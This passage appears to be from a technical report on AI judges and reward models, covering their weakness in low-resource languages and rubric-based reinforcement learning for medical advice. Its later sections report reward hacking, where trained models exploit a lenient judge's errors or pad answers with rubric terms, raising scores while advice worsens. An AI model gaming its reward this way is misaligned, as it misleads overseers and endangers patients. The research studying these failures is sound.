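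Prompted models lost an average of 3 points outside English, while the other two kinds lost more than 8. A developer choosing a judge for an unfamiliar language would therefore do better to start with a prompted model, although the best ones in this test were also much larger. These results are weak evidence about languages like Bodo. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the test's languages counts as low-resource, and adds Bengali and Kazakh for a similar test of judges that handle images.

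High accuracy on pairs can also hide a fault in the scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges the same questions and answers in all 23 languages and found that the judges scored the same content higher in languages with less text available. For prompted models, the gap between languages was about half a point on a scale of 1 to 5. The larger reward model from the Bodo tests ranked 93% of English safety pairs correctly and 87% of Ukrainian ones, yet a single pass mark for all languages accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

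In preference training, both answers to a prompt are usually in the same language, so a constant bonus for that language cancels out. The bonus matters when a safety filter uses the same pass mark for every language, or when a model in training can raise its score by switching language. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher scores where they were less certain, though this did not explain the whole effect. They describe the test's translations as professional, but Gureja and colleagues produced them with Google Translate and had people filter the results, so uneven translation may explain some of the score differences.

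### Where the 49 to 50% figure comes from

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), led from Pennsylvania State University, review 207 studies and conclude that reward models reach only 49 to 50% accuracy in low-resource languages. They argue that because this is no better than guessing, alignment after pretraining can do little in those languages, and safety has to be built in during pretraining.

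The 49 to 50% range comes from two versions of a reward model in *The Language Barrier*, neither of which did better than chance in low-resource languages. The basic version scored 49.4%, and the version with extra training examples meant to make it more consistent scored 49.9%. The review also cites Gureja and colleagues, but the lowest result among their ten best judges is 57.5%.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from one paper and needs replication, but elsewhere in the review they write that it holds regardless of model scale, which a test at a single size cannot show. They also credit Dang and colleagues with finding that reinforcement learning brought only a 2.4% improvement in low-resource languages. That number matches a result in *The Language Barrier*, where the harmful rate fell from 80.4% to 78.0%.

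The tests by Ghosal and colleagues come closest to a replication. Without examples in the prompt, their two reward models averaged 52.7% across four languages and three datasets, with individual results ranging from 43.8% to 62.5%. This supports the view that reward models are often close to useless in such languages, but not that they always are. RELIC's gains also show that a judge can improve without further pretraining.

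Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers, which averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% in 50 other dialects of English. Fine-tuning on the dialects nearly closed the gap, although the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 points more often in six of them. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that pretraining sets the limit. The improvement from fine-tuning is at least as striking, but a model that already knows English has far less to learn than one that has barely seen Bodo.

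### What judge errors do to training

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability $p$, and its errors are random, meaning that nothing about the answers predicts them. A correct label pushes the model one step in the right direction and a wrong label pushes it one step back. The average push is then

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

At 65% accuracy, 65 of every 100 labels move the model in the right direction and 35 move it in the wrong direction. The net gain is 30 steps, compared with 100 for perfect labels.

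Tripling the number of comparisons would restore the push but not the quality of the training. The answers in a pair also differ in length, wording and many other ways, so each comparison nudges the model in irrelevant directions too. These nudges largely cancel, and over $n$ comparisons they add up to only about $\sqrt{n}$ steps. The ratio of useful push to noise is therefore about $(2p-1)\sqrt{n}$, and keeping it constant takes

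$$n = \frac{n_{\mathrm{perfect}}}{(2p-1)^2}$$

With 100 perfect labels, the useful push is 100 steps and the noise is about 10. At 65% accuracy, reaching the same ratio of push to noise takes 1,111 comparisons, which give a useful push of 333 steps and noise of about 33.

| Accuracy of the judge | $2p-1$ | Comparisons needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 4 |
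| 65% | 0.30 | 11 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 54.3% (Bodo, no examples) | 0.09 | about 130 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

By this estimate, RELIC's improvement to 64.3% in Bodo would cut the number of comparisons needed from about 130 to 12. The formula helps explain why Wu and colleagues got good results from reward models with modest accuracy, since a machine can score many answers cheaply. Perfect labels are an unrealistic standard even for people. If two people agree on 63% of pairs and their errors are random and independent, each is right about 75% of the time, so human labels would require about four times as many comparisons as perfect ones.

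Real errors are seldom random. Imagine a judge that is right on 70% of ordinary pairs but on only 10% of pairs about weapons, which make up a tenth of the data. Its overall accuracy is 64%, which looks usable, but on weapons $2p-1$ is −0.8, so training pushes the model towards the dangerous answers, and more comparisons push it further. In Santali, a milder case, the judge was right on 43.8% of the safety data, so the average push there is in the wrong direction. Reversing every label would raise that accuracy to 56.2%, but it would do harm on HH-RLHF, where the judge was right 61% of the time.

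*The Language Barrier* suggests that treating a judge's errors as random is too optimistic. Reinforcement learning made the language model more harmful in both high-resource and low-resource languages. If the errors had been random, a judge with 63% accuracy should have slowly improved the model in high-resource languages, and one with 49% accuracy should have left it roughly unchanged in low-resource ones. The model may have learned to exploit the reward model's particular mistakes, or the training may have gone wrong in some other way.

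### Translating answers or reasoning in English

One remedy is to translate the answers into English and judge the translations. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bell and others in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers at detecting toxic text in most low-resource languages. Translation quality also matters. Gureja and colleagues found that judges scored 1 to 3 points higher on a test translated by Google Translate than on one translated by a weaker system.

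Lucas and colleagues object that translation adds cost and delay, can remove the cultural context that makes a remark harmful, and gives attackers another system to exploit. Translation can also hide errors, so a badly written Bodo answer may read well in English, and the judge would then reward poor Bodo. Translating first is therefore better for judging safety or facts than for judging language. Ghosal and colleagues did not compare it with RELIC, so it is unclear whether RELIC would beat it. A test on their data might also overstate how well translation works, because text that was originally in English is probably easier to translate back.

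A judge can instead read the original answer and reason in English. According to *mR3* (2025), which introduces reward models that reason before they score, many language models cannot reason coherently in low-resource languages. Reasoning in English avoids this problem but does not help a judge that cannot read the answer. An English reference answer, like those given to the Norwegian judge, would at least show it what a good reply should contain.

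### Panels of judges and checks by native speakers

If three judges are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 72% of the time. This reduces the number of comparisons needed to match one perfect label from about eleven to five. Each comparison now takes three judgments, so the panel makes more judgments in total and is worthwhile mainly when pairs of answers are scarcer than judging time. A panel doesn't help when each judge is right 50% of the time, and it hurts at 43.8%, where the majority is right only 41% of the time.

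The errors are unlikely to be independent either. Zhou and colleagues found that judges from different model families largely gave their highest and lowest scores to the same languages, so a vote would preserve that bias. Few researchers have tried panels in this setting. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found only one that combined the verdicts of several judges, while 15 relied on a single family of models. It also cites a test in 25 languages in which a judge's verdicts on the same content agreed poorly across languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common verdicts, that would mean agreeing about 65% of the time.

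Only native speakers can show whether a judge's errors are systematic. The survey found that 23 of the 33 papers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where the judge needed checking least. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those used the judge on answers in low-resource languages.

A small sample labeled by native speakers can show whether the judge does better than guessing. If the judge agrees with them on 65 of 100 pairs, its true rate of agreement is probably between about 56% and 74%. Labeling 100 pairs would take one person five to seven hours at the pace of the Norwegian judges. Telling 54% agreement from the 50% expected by guessing would take about 600 pairs. Each important kind of request needs its own sample, since a reversal like the one in the weapons example might not show up in an overall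 figure.

The speakers also need clear instructions. When Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to check their test, the speakers at first agreed with the original labels on 80% to 87% of pairs in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. Most disagreements arose because someone had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers filtered the data and discussed such cases with the speakers.

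## Medicine: scoring guides in place of expert answers

An AI judge can read medical advice in English but may be unable to assess whether it is correct. Doctors can, but their time is expensive, so a developer has to decide what to ask them for. In 2022, a team at Google asked clinicians for a few dozen example answers. Later projects have used rubrics, which an AI judge can apply to any number of answers.

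### Forty answers from clinicians

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) began with Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, already trained on demonstrations of many general tasks. It scored 67.6%, then a record, on MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. But clinicians judged that almost 30% of its written answers to patients' questions could lead to harm.

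The researchers asked five clinicians to write better answers. The clinicians dropped any question they could not answer well, which left 40 examples. Fine-tuning such a large model would have been costly, so the team used prompt tuning instead. This method places extra vectors, $P$, in front of those for the prompt's tokens. They do not correspond to any words, and training adjusts only these:

$$\min_{P}\; -\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid P, h, x, y_{<j})$$

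This is the SFT loss with $P$ and $h$ added to the input. Here $h$ is an ordinary written prompt with instructions or examples, $x$ is the patient's question and $y$ is the clinician's answer. The model's own parameters, $\theta$, do not change. The researchers called the result Med-PaLM.

A panel of nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 new questions without knowing where each answer came from. The table shows the percentage of answers with each property.

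| Property | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.2 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Contains wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

Forty examples brought the model close to the clinicians on the first three measures. Like LIMA's thousand examples, they worked on a model that already had most of the knowledge it needed. They did not reduce errors. The error rate rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference of about four answers that could be chance, but Med-PaLM still made mistakes far more often than the clinicians did. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write longer answers, which leave out less but have more room for errors. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

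Exam questions are no longer a useful test of the best models, but written advice is harder to mark. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026.

### From criteria to a reward

An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and the weighted sum becomes the reward for reinforcement learning:

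$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer fits the criterion's description and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1. Training treats a negative total as zero.

Suppose a patient who has diabetes and takes blood thinners asks what to do about a scalded hand. This invented rubric has four criteria:

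| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| See a clinician soon, because diabetes slows healing | 3 | Yes | No |
| Cover the burn with a clean, non-stick dressing | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding | −4 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **0.3** |

Answer A earns 8 of the 10 positive points. Answer B earns 7 and loses 4. Training then compares each answer's reward with the group's average, as in the Norwegian experiment.

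General principles can also serve as criteria, as in Constitutional AI, but a judge could not tell from a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" that ibuprofen is the problem here. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that one generic list of criteria worked less well than a separate rubric for each question.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the main public collection of medical rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations and involved 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. Gunjal and colleagues put the number of criteria at 48,000, or nearly ten per conversation. Writing ten criteria may take a physician as long as writing an example answer, but the rubric saves time later because it can score thousands of new answers, while a model can only imitate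 the example.

The scores depend on an AI judge, and physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three leading models with human experts in medicine and science. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights met and unmet criteria equally. This is within the range that HealthBench reports for agreement between physicians.

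OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 36.6 on the benchmark's hardest 1,000 conversations, up from 57.0 and 33.1 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, beyond which higher scores mean little. It recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own uses of a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on that test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5.

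These scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses about six points.

### Rubrics compared with expert answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In the three rubric rows of the table, the judge used the whole rubric to give each answer a single score from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than the weighted sum.

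| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge scores each answer without a guide | 23.9 |
| Judge compares each answer with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model that has not seen a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric by a model that has seen a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics written by a model did about as well as rubrics written by physicians, provided the model had a reference answer to work from. Much of the expertise therefore came from an expert's answer, which the model turned into a checklist. Without a reference answer, rubrics lost most of their advantage. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than comparing answers with a reference, but the gap in this table is only 0.3 points.

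The low score for SFT may not hold elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that SFT on example answers from a rubric dataset raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 26.1% to 35.1%, while reinforcement learning with rubrics raised it to 31.9%. But SFT lowered the model's MedQA score by 5.7 points, compared with 2.6 for rubric training. The source of the example answers probably matters, because physicians may write short answers and HealthBench tends to reward long ones.

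The test also favours models trained with rubrics, since it scores every model with criteria like those used in training. Gunjal and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to give rewards during training and to grade the main results. A model that had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done well whether or not its advice had improved.

### How a model exploits the judge

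Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested for this problem. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they collected the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, and they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check those judgments.

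With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini matched the three models' majority verdict on 83% of criteria before training, but reinforcement learning concentrated on the cases it got wrong. Some of the gain was real, since on HealthBench the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200 and still had three quarters of that improvement at step 450.

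The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the answer had met only part of a criterion. In the burn example, a judge might accept "see a doctor if it gets worse", although the criterion requires a visit soon because of the diabetes. In another third, the judge assumed something the answer had not stated. The rest were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that did not make the required point.

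Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when training had stopped helping, without using stronger judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it gave the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. This gap tracked the three stronger models' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In training with the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, although the reward kept rising.

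### How a model exploits the rubric

A stronger judge does not make up for what the rubric leaves out. After training with the stronger judge, the three checking models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

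The weights help explain this, since about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something and less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Nobody can list every false or distracting statement that an answer about a burn might contain, although a physician can list what it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they found an association, which doesn't prove that the weights caused the decline.

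*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* looked for the cause in the way points are added together. In the burn example, an answer that covers cooling and the dressing but never mentions a clinician would score 0.7, nearly as much as Answer A. The points for the dressing partly make up for the missing referral, and a model can mention a dressing without any clinical reasoning.

To measure the damage, the researchers scored Qwen3-4B on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each conversation, like the rubrics used in training. The other, which was not used in training, covers points physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

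| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Specific criteria (%) | Consensus criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum raised the first score and halved the second. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. In an emergency, another answer mentioned calling 911 only after more than 2,000 characters. Answers that were 42% shorter did hardly any better, so length was not the main cause. A length penalty like OpenAI's would correct the score but might not improve the advice.

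The researchers saw the problem before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward.

### Grouping the criteria

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

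$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer does what criterion $i$ requires, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the mistake. The group's weight, $\tilde{w}_k$, is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights.

In the burn example, suppose cooling and avoiding ibuprofen form one group with a weight of 9, the referral and the dressing form another with a weight of 5, and the model recommends seeing a clinician in 20% of its answers. Under the plain sum, learning to mention the dressing every time adds 0.2 to the average reward. With groups, it adds only 5/14 × 0.2, or 0.07, because the dressing counts only when the answer also includes the referral. Once the model always mentions the dressing, learning to give the referral every time adds 0.29, compared with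 0.24 under the sum. The drawback of grouping is that an answer that sends the patient to a clinician but omits the dressing loses the credit for both.

ProRubric also gives each group a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Most of the benefit came without this addition, and a single score for the whole rubric worked about as well. None of these changes restored the consensus score to its level before training. SFT on the example answers raised it to 66.3%, so for this small model demonstrations were still the safer choice where someone could supply them.

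*RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faults in model-written rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model does not train against a fixed rubric.

### Answers that a program can check

Some medical questions have an answer that a program can check, such as a diagnosis code, an exam option or a calculated dose. Using a program to check answers removes the AI judge and most of its errors. Gunjal and colleagues treat this kind of check as a rubric with one criterion. They cite Med-RLVR, which used this method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice clinical questions and achieved better accuracy than supervised training.

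One of their examples shows why checking a single number is not enough to grade an answer. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 units. The reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. A program that checked for 780 would reward an overdose, while one that checked for 150 would score a lucky guess as highly as sound reasoning.

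The rubric for this question gives five points for the formula, five for the safe dose and four for explaining why the first dose is smaller. But an answer that recommended all 780 units at once could still earn 9 of the 22 positive points for the formula, the patient's data and a correct reading of the base deficit, and would lose one point for not mentioning the danger. For a dose, a developer could combine the two approaches by giving no reward unless the number falls within a safe range. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which a mixture of checkable answers and rubrics beat either alone.

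Neither a program nor a rubric can check everything that makes advice safe. A rubric can reward a model for asking what medicines a patient takes, but scoring a single answer does not show whether the model uses the patient's reply well. Advice that suits one patient may also endanger another. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) cites a study in which ratings of identical advice fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 once evaluators considered a highly vulnerable user's circumstances. Neither method can measure whether the patient understood the advice, followed it and recovered.

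### Whether science shows the same pattern

Researchers have also written rubrics for law and finance, but science is the closest comparison to medicine because several of the same studies trained models on both. The results in science are more favourable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, from 41.1% to 44.7%, and Qwen3-8B's from 42.9% to 49.8%. Rubric training slightly lowered both models' scores on MedQA, the medical equivalent.

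Science rubrics are harder to exploit by just mentioning relevant terms. They often require a derivation, and in 195 of 300 cases adding a relevant term to an answer left the reward unchanged. Even so, the score on criteria not used in training fell by 11 points in science, compared with 29 in medicine and 7 in general conversation. It rose by 16 in creative and practical writing. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a smaller decline in science than in medicine, with the stronger judge's rating of overall quality falling by 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point.

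The science results are less certain because they depend on which model judges the answers. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model's 90% of the time. In medicine, both judges favoured the untrained model. The problem is therefore not limited to medicine, but its size varies with what the criteria require.

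### Checks by physicians

Most of this evidence, including the finding that rubric training made advice worse, comes from AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on individual criteria, which does not show that doctors would share the judges' overall preference for the original model.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a larger check, in which physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A second group of physicians then compared these with answers by several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, a commercial model, above the physicians' on accuracy, completeness and every other quality they considered. The model also less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information.

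OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of rubrics. The company reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria for measuring its models. It does not say how much of the improvement came from training on those criteria and how much from a stronger base model. Still, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 on HealthBench's consensus criteria, the kind on which Qwen3-4B fell to 26, so the decline in the small Qwen models is not inevitable.

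### Medical advice in low-resource languages

When someone asks a model about a burn in isiZulu, the model has seen little text in the language, and few clinicians have written example answers in it. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) assembled more than 800,000 medical questions and other items in 20 languages, seven of them low-resource, and found large performance gaps between languages. Training on the multilingual data raised average scores by nearly 40% relative to the original models, and more than tripled performance in the best low-resource case, where the original model had done very badly.

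Translating advice from English can introduce new dangers. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a comparison of translated hospital discharge instructions. ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more errors of clinical importance in Haitian Creole.

Rubrics have an advantage over translated demonstrations because the model in training never imitates a rubric's wording. A judge could use an English rubric to score isiZulu answers without teaching the model translationese, so a physician who speaks only English could supply much of the medical knowledge. Similarly, Samuel and colleagues gave their Norwegian judge English reference answers. The studies of rubric training in medicine were not designed to compare languages, so the idea still needs a direct test.

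It would also need a model that sometimes gives good advice in isiZulu and a judge that can recognise it. Judges can be far too lenient even in English. Before any training, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed a criterion in 37% of the medical judgements that Mahmoud and colleagues checked. A judge that is weak in the language, like the reward models in Bodo, might give nearly the same reward to safe and dangerous answers.

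Some criteria need rewriting rather than translation. "Go to the emergency department" is sound advice near a hospital, but a patient who lives a day's journey away also needs to know what to do in the meantime. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a multilingual assistant for maternal health, separates cases that need same-day care from those that need immediate care. It also notes that there is little research on suitable safety criteria for global health. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), a study in Nepali, reports that most tests of health advice use English and well-resourced settings, and often measure only accuracy.

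*HealMed* (2026) starts from questions and reference answers that experts have checked in the target language. An AI judge then scores each response for safety and agreement with the reference. The method brings in local medical knowledge, but its scores still depend on the judge reading the language correctly. To check the judge, a developer needs people who know both medicine and isiZulu. A native speaker without medical training could confirm that an answer reads naturally but miss that it recommends ibuprofen to someone on blood thinners.
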